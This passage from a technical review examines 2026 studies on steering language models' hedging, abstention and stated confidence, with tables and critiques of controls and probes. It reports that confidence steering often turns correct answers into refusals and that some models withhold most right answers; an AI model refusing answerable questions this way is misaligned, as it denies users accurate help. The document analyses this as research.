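| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

The paper's headline result is a drop in confident hallucinations that averages about 30% in relative terms. Ji and colleagues contrast their method with abstention, since they want models to express uncertainty in the text of an answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, most of the drop came from abstention. Confident hallucinations fell by 10.1 points, of which only 3.4 became hedged wrong answers and 6.7 became refusals. Refusals rose by 8.8 points in total, so in net terms the other 2.1 points, about one new refusal in four, replaced correct answers.

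Mistral shows the same pattern more strongly, and its refusals on PopQA rose from 15.4% to 43.6%. Qwen and the 70B Llama come closer to the intended result, because more of their wrong answers became hedged answers than refusals. The best result was for Qwen on TriviaQA at the highest strength tested, where confident hallucinations fell from 37.9% to 18.6% while correct answers fell only from 58.6% to 57.9%.

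In one of the paper's examples, hedging turns into refusal as the steering strength α increases. The model was asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River. Without steering, it correctly named the Harlem River. At α = 0.14 and α = 0.70, it expressed uncertainty and then gave the same answer. At α = 1.4, it replied that it could not verify the name. One would expect this shift from a vector built mostly from declined questions.

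Steering added doubt mainly to incorrect responses. In Llama 3.1 8B, average verbal uncertainty rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for incorrect responses and only from 0.17 to 0.20 for correct ones, though the added refusals probably account for part of the larger rise. This selectivity comes from the entropy estimate, which determines where to steer, since the vector contains no information about which answers are wrong.

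### Random vectors as a control

If the direction matters, a random vector of the same strength should have much less effect on the same answers. Ji and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of confident hallucinations.

| Dataset | No steering | Random vector | Verbal uncertainty feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 |
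| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 |

On TriviaQA, steering with random vectors produced about three-quarters of the feature's improvement. The feature's advantage was 1.1 points, or 11 questions in a test set of 1,000, which could easily be chance. On the other two datasets, random vectors produced only 36% and 40% of the feature's improvement. The control therefore supports the claim that the direction matters, but it also shows that comparisons with an unsteered model overstate the direction's effect.

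The reason random vectors help at all is unclear. They barely changed the average doubt in incorrect responses, which went from 0.37 to 0.38 on NQ-Open. Perhaps any disturbance makes a model less likely to produce a shaky answer. The difference may also come from the counting. Ji and colleagues treat every wrong answer from the unsteered model as confident, because hedged ones were rare, but after steering they count only those below the threshold. If a few of the original wrong answers were hedged, this change alone would slightly lower the rate of confident wrong answers. Ji and colleagues report no correct-answer or refusal rates for random vectors, so it's impossible to tell whether random steering had a better or worse trade-off.

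Another result suggests that choosing which answers to steer matters about as much as choosing the direction. Sampling ten answers per question takes a lot of compute, so Ji and colleagues also tried linear probes that estimate both uncertainties from the question alone. With these estimates, the feature reduced confident hallucinations only to 22.3% on TriviaQA and 29.7% on PopQA, slightly worse than random vectors guided by the sampled estimates. On NQ-Open, however, the probe version reduced them to 28.5%, a much lower rate than with random vectors.

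The prompt used to find the vector includes an instruction to hedge when the model is unsure, but the correction starts from a plain prompt. The paper has no results for the hedging prompt on its own, which would be an obvious comparison.

### A judge used twice

The judge model's scores determine which questions define the vector and measure whether steering worked. If the scores reflect something other than doubt, such as length or an apologetic tone, the vector will encode that property and the evaluation will count changes in it as successful steering.

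Ji and colleagues raise this problem and use a second way of scoring answers to address it. They wrote about 50 stock phrases of uncertainty and used an unrelated model to measure how similar each answer was to them in meaning. A vector built from these scores closely matched the original from the middle layers onwards. Adding it to Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA also raised the judge's scores for doubt. Vectors built with two other judge models, from the Mixtral and Qwen families, were also similar to the original.

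This makes it unlikely that the vector reflects a quirk of one judge. It's still unclear what the vector represents, because the list of phrases mixes hedges ("This is just an educated guess, but...") with abstentions ("No idea, sorry"), as does the judge's scale. The judge also still scored the steered answers, and the human raters checked only unsteered ones. A better test would have people rate steered answers, scoring hedging and abstention separately.

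### Hedges, abstentions and numbers

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026), a later study, did separate them. It tested Qwen3-4B on short puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. The model should say where the object *is* if the text rules out two boxes, and where it *might* be if the text rules out only one. On the uncertain puzzles, the model was overconfident in 14% of cases when it answered in a sentence, 27% when "I don't know" was an option, and 80% when it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5.

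They did not use a steering vector. They used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express part of a layer's computation as many separate features, only a few of them active at once. They picked the 20 features that were most specific to uncertain puzzles and did most to produce words such as "might". Then they multiplied those features' activations on the puzzles that the model had answered too confidently:

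- **Sentences:** boosting the features 2.5 times corrected 32 of 34 errors.
- **Abstention:** boosting them three times changed 30 of 82 errors to "I don't know".
- **Scores:** the same boost corrected 1 of 241 errors.

Suppressing the 20 features removed all hedging from the model's answers to puzzles it had handled correctly, while random features had almost no effect. Hedging and abstention therefore share some mechanisms in this model, which gives Ji and colleagues' single scale some support. The overlap is only partial, though, because features that fixed nearly all the hedging errors fixed only about a third of the abstention errors. On the puzzles, Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted the features only where the model had been overconfident, so we can't tell from those results how often the same boost would make the model hedge when it was right to be certain. In a second test, they boosted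 the features regardless of the model's original answer, using 140 questions about probable and improbable actions, such as starting a fire with kindling or eating soup with a bucket. This made answers about improbable actions steadily less certain but left the most certain answers about probable ones intact. The puzzles test whether a model notices that a text leaves a question open, which is different from noticing a gap in its own knowledge.

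The numerical score barely moved because the model put an average probability of 0.95 on "5" in the cases it got wrong. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), steering does shift stated confidence, but with a vector made for that purpose.

### Longer answers

Ji and colleagues tested answers of about one sentence and list this as a limitation. Obule's (2026) master's thesis, *Preemptive Hallucination Control in LLMs Using Representation Engineering with Uncertainty Aware Steering*, offers some evidence on freer text. Obule also let uncertainty set the steering strength, but steered towards truthfulness instead of doubt and adjusted the strength at each token.

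A judge model rated free-form answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness and informativeness. With a fixed steering strength, 90% of Llama 2 7B Chat's answers were truthful and 90% were informative. When the strength varied with each token's uncertainty, 83% were truthful and 98% were informative. Obule read the outputs and found them longer and more speculative, so the rise in informativeness is probably not an improvement. The same change made Mistral 7B slightly less truthful (94% to 92%) and clearly less informative (100% to between 81% and 88%, depending on the uncertainty measure). A third model, Qwen 1.5 7B, often produced nonsense. At a fixed strength, 95% of its answers were truthful and 3% were informative, presumably because nonsense rarely contains false claims.

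The results were probably poor because uncertainty about the next token is a weak predictor of whether a statement is wrong. A model may be uncertain between two words that would both be fine. Obule compared tokens from correct and incorrect answers at the steered layers of Llama 2 7B. The probability that a token from an incorrect answer had higher uncertainty than one from a correct answer was between 0.50 and 0.52, where 0.50 is chance.

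Semantic entropy avoids that problem by grouping answers by meaning, but it would have a different one in long text. The Grand National answers that Ji and colleagues print are only two or three sentences each, yet small disagreements about the jockey hid the fact that the answers agreed on the horse. Ten full paragraphs about the race would almost never match in every detail, so the entropy would be near its maximum for nearly every question. The gap rule would then add doubt to the whole paragraph, including the horse's name.

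## Steering stated confidence to match a model's accuracy

Ji and colleagues changed the wording of answers. Miao and Ungar, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, instead steer the model's stated confidence, a rating from 0 to 100. They want the rating for each question to match how often the model gets that question right. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

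### Three prompts and two signals

Miao and Ungar use three prompts, so that they can study rating and solving separately:

- **Answer only:** solve the problem step by step, with no mention of confidence.
- **Rating only:** rate your confidence that you can solve the problem, but don't solve it.
- **Both:** give the rating, then solve the problem.

With the rating-only prompt, the model rates its chance of answering the question correctly, rather than the correctness of a particular answer. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of rating, also distinguishes them. A rating given before any working estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, and one given afterwards estimates whether the answer it reached is right. If a model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the ideal rating in advance is 60, but a user who sees one attempt can't tell from that rating whether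 the attempt is correct.

Miao and Ungar measure accuracy by having the model attempt each problem repeatedly and recording the share of correct answers. They then train a linear probe to predict that share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer.

Building the steering vector for confidence requires examples of low ratings, which these models rarely give, so Miao and Ungar add notes to the rating-only prompt. They use 11 versions, or framings, with target ratings from 10–20 to 95–100. The most cautious note describes the model as extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities. Others encourage caution, honesty or trust in its own reasoning, and the version with the highest target has no note. They compute the vector with contrastive activation addition, as the difference between average activations at high and low confidence.

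### How accuracy and confidence relate

Miao and Ungar found that the probe for accuracy and a similar probe for the rating point in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Such a low value is unremarkable in a space this large, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. But if a model's ratings followed its accuracy closely, one would expect the two directions to be much more similar.

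Probes at right angles can still give related readings. On a graph of height against weight, the axes are at right angles, but taller people tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar checked for this by extracting ten predictive directions for each signal. The average angle between the two sets was 76–80°, close to the 79° for random sets. Deleting the ten accuracy directions left the rating probe with 96–99% of its predictive power. Deleting the ten rating directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%, depending on the layer. The correlation between the two sets of readings was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers and reached 0.40 at its strongest, so the signals are better described as mostly separate than as independent.

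Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found similar evidence in the Qwen 2.5 family. They compared stated confidence with hidden-state probes and with agreement among sampled answers. Across five models, the rank correlation between stated confidence and these other signals was only 0.086.

The relation changes when Miao and Ungar replace probe weights with contrastive directions, which are differences between averages. The directions for accuracy and confidence align slightly when the model only rates itself (cosine up to +0.26), but oppose each other when it must also solve the problem (cosine as low as −0.63). In the second case, moving an activation towards high confidence also moves it towards the activations of problems the model tends to get wrong.

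Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". They hypothesize that hard problems produce strong activations related to effort, which the model treats as a sign of engagement. This would inflate its ratings on the problems it performs worst on.

The name is also misleading because the combined prompt asks for the rating first, before the model has written any working. The disruption must therefore come from being told to solve the problem, or from internal preparation for doing so. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared ratings before and after solving in five open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The later ratings were generally better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with the largest gains in mathematics. The contamination effect is therefore a reason to ask for an advance rating in a separate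 prompt, but it is not evidence that reasoning makes models worse at judging their own answers.

### Moving the rating

Adding the confidence vector raises ratings and subtracting it lowers them. A vector built on MATH, used without adjustment, also shifted ratings in the intended direction on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

In another test, Miao and Ungar took vectors from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and added them to the instruction-tuned versions. The table shows the average rating at each steering strength.

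| Instruction-tuned model | α = −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 39.2 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.6 | 75.5 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 94.1 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.3 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 93.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 94.6 |

The base model's direction still clearly changes the confidence rating in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. Miao and Ungar take this to mean that instruction tuning doesn't erase the confidence signal, and that overconfident chat models may just fail to express it in their stated confidence. In Mistral the effect is much weaker, and small positive steering strengths slightly lower the rating.

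The response is also far from linear, so doubling the steering strength can much more than double the effect. In Llama, the first step down from zero lowers the average rating by 2 points and the next by almost 47.

### A separate strength for each question

Like Ji and colleagues, Miao and Ungar set the steering strength separately for each question. Their method has two stages.

The probe estimates the model's accuracy on the question. Isotonic regression then converts this estimate into a target rating. It rescales the probe's estimates to fit held-out data without reversing their order.

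To choose a steering strength, Miao and Ungar try every value from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 on validation questions and record the average rating at each. They then fit a smooth curve to the results and use it to find the strength that produces the rating they want.

For example, in the Llama row above, a target of 60 lies between 39.2 (α = −0.50) and 85.8 (α = −0.25), and a straight line between them gives α ≈ −0.39. The curve is steep here, so an error of 0.05 in the strength would change the rating by about 9 points.

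The strength depends only on the target, so two questions with a target of 60 get the same downward push even if, without steering, the model would have rated one at 95 and the other at 50. Ji and colleagues' rule for hedging instead depends on the gap between the current and desired doubt.

The final rating is the average of 50 steered responses to the rating-only prompt. Miao and Ungar compare it with the model's accuracy over 50 separate attempts at the problem. They also test two alternatives that need no steering vector: the probability the model assigns to its answer's tokens, and a prompting method from *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The table gives calibration error on MATH in percentage points.

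| Model | Token probability | SteerConf | Unsteered rating | Steered rating | Reduction from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 73.5 | 24.3 | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.0 | 19.5 | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

The first version of the paper describes the reduction as 4–7 times, which matches only the results for Llama. The steered rating is still the best calibrated of the four in every model.

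Calibration error understates the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, because ratings that are too high cancel out ratings that are too low within each bin. The average gap for a single question is larger, but steering still reduced it substantially, from 20.2 to 10.5 points in Llama, from 40.0 to 9.3 in Mistral and from 36.9 to 11.8 in Qwen.

These results don't establish how well the steered ratings separate easy questions from hard ones. In Miao and Ungar's analysis of the ten-direction sets, the activations explained at most about 30% of the variation in accuracy between questions. The mean squared gap for steered Llama was 0.024. If its ratings explained no more than 30% of the variation, the standard deviation of accuracy on the test questions was at most about 18 points. Giving every question the same average rating would then have produced a mean squared gap of at most about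 0.034, which is not much worse, and a calibration error of zero. The probe behind the targets may have explained more than 30% of the variation, however. An AUROC or a comparison with a constant rating would help show how well the steered ratings separate the questions.

Ghosh and colleagues found this problem in real data. On 842 questions for which they had all three signals, stated confidence had half the calibration error of agreement among sampled answers (3.3 points against 6.8) because it stayed close to the average accuracy. But it also had only half the resolution, which measures how well a signal sorts questions by their chance of a correct answer.

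The token-probability column is a weak baseline for a different reason, which is that token probabilities depend on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) scored identical answers after different prompts. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. A calibration error of 70 points may therefore reflect the prompt used to measure the probability as much as what the model knows.

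### Comparison with SteerConf

SteerConf works by prompting, despite its name, and needs no access to activations. It asks each question five times, with instructions that range from "very cautious" to "very confident", and combines the results:

c = μ × (share of the most common answer) × 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the average of the five ratings and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose a model gives ratings of 40, 75, 80, 80 and 90, and the same answer four times out of five. Multiplying the average rating of 73% by 0.8 for the agreement between answers and by 0.81 for the spread of the ratings gives a final confidence of 47%. If all five answers agreed, the final confidence would be 59%.

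Neither factor can exceed 1, so SteerConf can only lower the average. That helps models that are badly overconfident. In Zhou, Jin and colleagues' own tests, it cut GPT-3.5's average calibration error from 41.8 to 20.7 points when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. But when the original error is small, SteerConf can lower confidence too far. It raised the error of LLaMA 3 70B on business ethics questions from 15.0 to 26.5. It may also have overcorrected Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, where it tripled an initial error of 14.9.

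The comparison also favours steering because Miao and Ungar's method learns from questions with known answers, both to train the probe and to rescale its output, while SteerConf uses no labelled questions. A fairer test would rescale SteerConf's scores, or the unsteered ratings, on the same held-out questions. That alone could remove much of the calibration error, although it would not improve how either method ranks the questions.

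### A direction for confidence, or for following a suggestion?

Four of the 11 framings include suggested confidence values, such as "below 20 for most problems" or 40–70 for most answers. Activations at the end of these prompts reflect the suggestion as well as any change in the model's confidence. The vector could therefore represent confidence, compliance with a request for caution, or a preference for large numbers over small ones. The honesty vector from 2023 has a similar problem.

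The transfer from base models doesn't resolve this, because a base model continues text plausibly, and a small number is plausible after a note with instructions to give ratings below 20.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, built vectors from trials in which the model gave high or low confidence ratings under the same instruction, which did not suggest a rating. Because the questions differed between high and low trials, the vectors may also pick up topic or difficulty. Framings avoid this problem by changing the instruction while keeping the question the same. If both designs gave similar vectors in the same model, that would be good evidence for a direction that represents confidence.

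A simpler check would be to ask the model for the probability that its answer is *wrong*. Adding a confidence vector should lower the stated probability, while adding a vector for large numbers should raise it.

Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest testing a steering vector on more than one measure of confidence. They asked the same models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, to choose one of five verbal labels, and to decide whether to answer or pass under a scoring rule that penalised errors. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.126 with the labels and −0.069 with the decisions. Even when the models rated themselves at 90 or higher, they passed 27% of the time. A vector that changes the rating might therefore leave the labels and decisions unchanged. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) interprets the rating as a sign of willingness to commit.

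### What steering adds to the probe

The probe estimates the model's accuracy, and steering makes the model state roughly that estimate. An operator could skip the steering and show the user the probe's estimate directly. This would be the most informative baseline, but Miao and Ungar's comparison doesn't include it. The steering strength depends only on the probe's target, so steering adds no new information about whether the model can solve the problem. The model's own variation around the target could improve the estimate, but it could also add noise.

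In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on two reasoning models and tested them on four sets of factual questions. Confidence read directly from the probes had 5–38 times lower calibration error than the confidence the models stated.

Xi and colleagues still want the model to state the number, because users of a text-only service can't access its activations. But steering needs that access too, so anyone who can steer the rating can also read the probe. Xi and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the confidence figures in a model's sampled responses with the probe's estimates and fine-tuning the model on the result. The fine-tuned model needs neither a probe nor a steering vector. For Qwen3-14B, this cut calibration error from 17.8 to 2.4 points on questions like those used in training, and from 54.2 to 11.3 on other kinds.

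Steering could still be useful if it made the rest of an answer consistent with the rating, such as by getting the model to check its work when its confidence is low. Miao and Ungar's method doesn't do this, because it generates the solution and the steered rating in separate passes. The method's clearest contribution is causal evidence that the vector affects the rating.

Miao and Ungar also conclude that the models know how accurate they are but fail to say so. However, a probe can predict accuracy without the model having any self-knowledge, for example by recognising that some kinds of problem are harder. Ghosh and colleagues compared probes with a classifier that used only the words in the question. At the earliest layer where a probe became useful, it failed to beat the classifier in 12 of 24 cases. Many probes did better at later layers, and they predicted whether a model's answers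 would agree with one another, not whether they would be right. Accuracy probes still need the same control. Kale's results also suggest caution about mathematics, where the best probes applied before solving reduced calibration error by only 1 point compared with stated confidence, against 18 points for factual questions.

The method needs questions with checkable answers, since the probe learns from a record of right and wrong attempts, which essay writing doesn't provide. Miao and Ungar tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the results may differ in larger ones.

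The target can also become inaccurate when the questions change. Xi and colleagues found that a probe trained on trivia still ranked a model's answers to mathematics problems by their chance of being right, but its percentages were no longer accurate. A steering method that relied on that probe would move each confidence rating towards the wrong number.

Repeating an answer in conversation poses a similar risk. In Tran's (2026) *Not One Belief*, a probe trained on Qwen 2.5 7B's first answers gave higher readings when the model repeated a wrong answer at the user's request. The pattern did not replicate on new questions in four of the six models tested, and the probe read activations from the answer instead of the question. Where the pattern does hold, matching stated confidence to the probe's readings would make the model sound surer of a wrong answer with each repetition.

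## Whether a confidence direction tracks being right or being willing to commit

Miao and Ungar's vector changes a model's confidence rating, but it is unclear what the rating measures. It could estimate the chance that an answer is right. It could also reflect how willing the model is to commit to the answer, in which case raising it would make the model commit more readily without making it more accurate. Three 2026 papers with Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind as first or only author are relevant to this question.

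### When a model forms its confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, compares two accounts of how a model rates its confidence. In the first, the model works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it. In the second, it assesses an answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result in its activations, and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

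The order of the text in the prompt makes it possible to test whether the model works out its confidence before or after it reaches the request for a rating. The main prompt gives Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, a trivia question and the model's own earlier answer, followed by a newline. It then lists ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ends with "Confidence:", after which the model writes its rating. A transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it, so at the newline the model has not yet reached the request. If it works out its confidence only on request, steering at the newline should have little effect on the rating.

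The researchers built a steering vector from the difference in mean activations between 25 trials rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", all with correct answers. Adding this vector at the newline raised the model's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21–25 of 62. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30–35. This order is consistent with the model storing an assessment at the newline and copying it to the colon later. Steering had no effect at the token just after the newline or at the colon before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token.

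Other interventions support the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, confidence ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the newline's original activation at layer 25 alone recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activation recovered none. Transplanting the newline activation from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

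These results support stored confidence, though it is probably not the only mechanism. Blocking attention from the final colon to the newline changed about 21% of ratings with a short prompt, compared with about 10% for a control, but had no effect with the longer prompt. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues suggest that the information can also travel through the tokens in between. The prompt also begins with a statement that the model will see an answer it gave earlier, which might itself trigger an assessment. The experiments therefore show that confidence forms before the request for a rating, but they are weaker evidence that it forms whenever a model answers a question.

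For steering, the token position matters as much as the layer. Probes could read confidence from positions where steering did nothing, so a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show where to add a vector. The stored assessment also can't explain Miao and Ungar's results, because their models gave a rating before answering.

The stored state contains information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and the newline activations explained a further 38%. This extra information could be a better judgement of the answer's quality or something unrelated to whether the answer is right.

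### The decision–truth gap

Kumaran's June 2026 paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tests this with three separate prompts:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It sees the question and its answer, and rates its confidence in one of the ten classes or from 0 to 100.
3. It sees them again and either commits, which means that a user will see the answer, or abstains, which replaces the answer with "I don't know".

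The first two prompts don't mention the choice to come. Kumaran then measures how well the rating predicts the decision and how well it predicts whether the answer is right:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The gap is the difference between two probabilities. The first is the chance that an answer the model commits to has a higher rating than one it withholds, and the second is the chance that a right answer has a higher rating than a wrong one. For Gemma 4 31B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions adapted to four options, class ratings scored 0.80 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, so they were barely better than chance at identifying right answers. The gap was +0.26.

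The table compares class ratings with calibrated token probabilities. These are the probabilities each model gave its chosen options, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder exam with ten options per question. All four models answered without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Questions | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Gap for class ratings | Gap for token probabilities |
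|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | SimpleQA | 62.2% | 75.1% | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SimpleQA | 14.1% | 16.9% | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 65.1% | 84.6% | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SimpleQA | 6.8% | 13.1% | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU-Pro | 78.1% | 85.0% | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | MMLU-Pro | 2.4% | 10.3% | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | MMLU-Pro | 60.8% | 78.9% | +0.14 | +0.02 |
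| Qwen 3 235B | MMLU-Pro | 18.1% | 40.5% | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The gap ranges from +0.05 to +0.26 for class ratings and is similar for numerical ratings (−0.05 to +0.25). Token probabilities have a gap of −0.06 to +0.14, so they mostly predict the two outcomes about equally well, although Gemma 3 and GPT-4o are clear exceptions on SimpleQA.

The models' decisions about which answers to withhold were often poor. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 raised the accuracy of the answers it gave only from 57.8% to 58.6% by withholding others. GPT-4o raised its accuracy from 63.7% to about 80%, but withheld nearly two-thirds of its right answers. A rating that predicts decisions like Gemma 4's can't also reliably show whether an answer is right.

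The decisions also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The standard prompt includes a warning that some questions have no correct answer and that it is "better to be safe than sorry". Removing that warning lowered GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for ratings remained. These gaps also appeared in four reasoning models, where they were positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of +0.16.

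### Could abstention just be a threshold?

A simpler explanation for the gap is that the rating is only a rough estimate of correctness, which the model uses to decide when to abstain. Suppose the model abstains whenever the rating falls below 60. The rating then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, because it determines the decision. If its AUROC for correctness is 0.7, the gap is +0.3, even though the rating estimates only correctness.

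Kumaran's reply uses token probabilities as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness. For each model and dataset, Kumaran fits

rating = a + b × token probability + remainder

and tests what the remainder predicts. If a rating were just a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran argues, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome. In fact, the remainder from class ratings still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, with a median of 0.49. The reverse analysis removed ratings from token probabilities. What was left predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

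This reply works only if errors in the rating don't affect the decision. Suppose the evidence for two answers is equally strong, at 60, but the model rates one 70 and the other 50. If it commits to answers it rates 60 or above, it commits to the first and withholds the second. Subtracting the evidence from the ratings leaves +10 and −10, which predict the decision perfectly but are unrelated to correctness. This looks just like Kumaran's result, even though the model is only estimating correctness badly.

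Since the rating and the decision come from separate prompts, the remainder must reflect something stable that influences both. It could be a readiness to commit or a persistent mistake about which answers are right. Kumaran claims only that the rating tracks commitment more closely than correctness, and doesn't deny that it is a form of confidence. Under either reading, steering along the remainder changes which answers the model stands by without favouring the right ones.

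Kumaran also points to cases where the remainder was lower for right answers than for wrong ones. The method alone can produce this result. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave a numerical rating of 100 in 98.6% of cases. Subtracting a multiple of the token probability from a near-constant leaves little except the token probability with its sign reversed. The token probability's own AUROC for correctness was about 0.79, so reversing it would give about 0.21, almost exactly the remainder's AUROC of 0.215. Ratings less tightly clustered near 100 could show a weaker version of the same effect.

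### Reading the decision in advance

Kumaran also found evidence in Gemma 4's activations, which doesn't depend on that subtraction. Using activations from layer 38 at the token just after the answer, before the prompt to commit or abstain, a linear probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the best scores were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the decision appears only once there is an answer to assess.

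Kumaran calls the state after the answer "commit-readiness". The probe directions for the decision and for correctness were almost at right angles, much as Miao and Ungar found for stated confidence and accuracy. The results for Gemma 3 were nearly the same, with scores of 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

The probe also predicted the decision better than the two kinds of rating and the token probabilities combined, by about 0.12 in Gemma 4 and 0.30 in Gemma 3. A rating therefore reflects only part of the state that precedes the decision.

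### Steering the part that token probabilities don't explain

To find out whether this state affects the decision, Kumaran built two steering vectors for Gemma 4 from its activations just after the answer. One was the difference in mean activations between the 100 trials with the highest class ratings and the 100 with the lowest. The other used token probability instead of class ratings. Both were built only from trials with correct answers, so neither contrasts right answers with wrong ones.

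The two vectors overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35–0.48 at layers 31–40. Kumaran removed the shared part from the rating vector v:

v′ = v − (v·u)u

Here u is the token-probability vector scaled to length 1. The result, v′, is perpendicular to u and keeps 77–88% of v's squared length. Kumaran corrected the token-probability vector in the same way. In Gemma 3, the original vectors were too similar to separate, with a cosine of about 0.80 at the most relevant layer, so the experiment covers only one model.

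Kumaran then added or subtracted v′ at the last token of the commit-or-abstain prompt, one layer at a time, scaled to 12% of the activation's length. On 200 held-out trials, steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by a smaller amount. The paper shows the sizes of these changes only in a graph. Kumaran suggests that the second effect was smaller because Gemma 4 abstained on only 15.3% of SimpleQA questions to begin with, so the rate had little room to fall. The corrected token-probability vector also shifted abstention.

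The low starting rate also makes the larger effect, the rise in abstention, harder to interpret. A disturbance that only made the choice between committing and abstaining more random would also raise abstention from 15% towards 50%. The paper describes no control with random vectors, which had a noticeable effect in Ji and colleagues' experiments. The two pushes had opposite effects, which is evidence against pure disruption, but that evidence would be stronger if the fall in abstention were larger.

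The experiment also can't show an improvement in accuracy, because the model had already chosen its answers and steering could only change which ones it withheld. Kumaran measured how many answers the model withheld, but the share of newly withheld answers that were wrong would be a more useful measure of truthfulness.

### Sufficient but not necessary

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, another 2026 study, started from the other signal, uncertainty in the model's probabilities for answer options on factual questions. It identified directions in the residual stream that correlate with this uncertainty. These directions carried over to other datasets, to stated confidence, and to delegation, in which the model hands a question over instead of answering it. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated.

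Removing the directions had weaker and more selective effects. The study concludes that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary for it, which suggests that the model can reach the same decision in other ways. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found something similar in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Restoring the activation at the newline after its answer recovered much of its confidence, but replacing that activation with an average did no more harm than a control, apparently because the reasoning before the answer contained the same information.

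Directions derived from ratings and directions derived from token probabilities can both change a model's willingness to answer, so a researcher who sees abstention fall after adding a "confidence" vector can't tell from that result which signal the vector contains. If subtracting a direction fails to make a model more cautious, the model may still have a confidence signal elsewhere.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* provides further evidence that confidence ratings and decisions share a source. Training Llama 3.1 8B only on whether to answer or delegate carried over to a separate test of its stated confidence. Intervening on the relevant directions changed the model's confidence reports but left the accuracy of its answers largely intact.

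### More answers, right and wrong

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured both abstention and accuracy under steering. They gave Gemma 3 27B four possible answers to each SimpleQA question and a fifth option to abstain. They built their steering vector by comparing trials where the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining with trials where the two probabilities were closer. The vector is therefore at least partly a direction for answering rather than abstaining.

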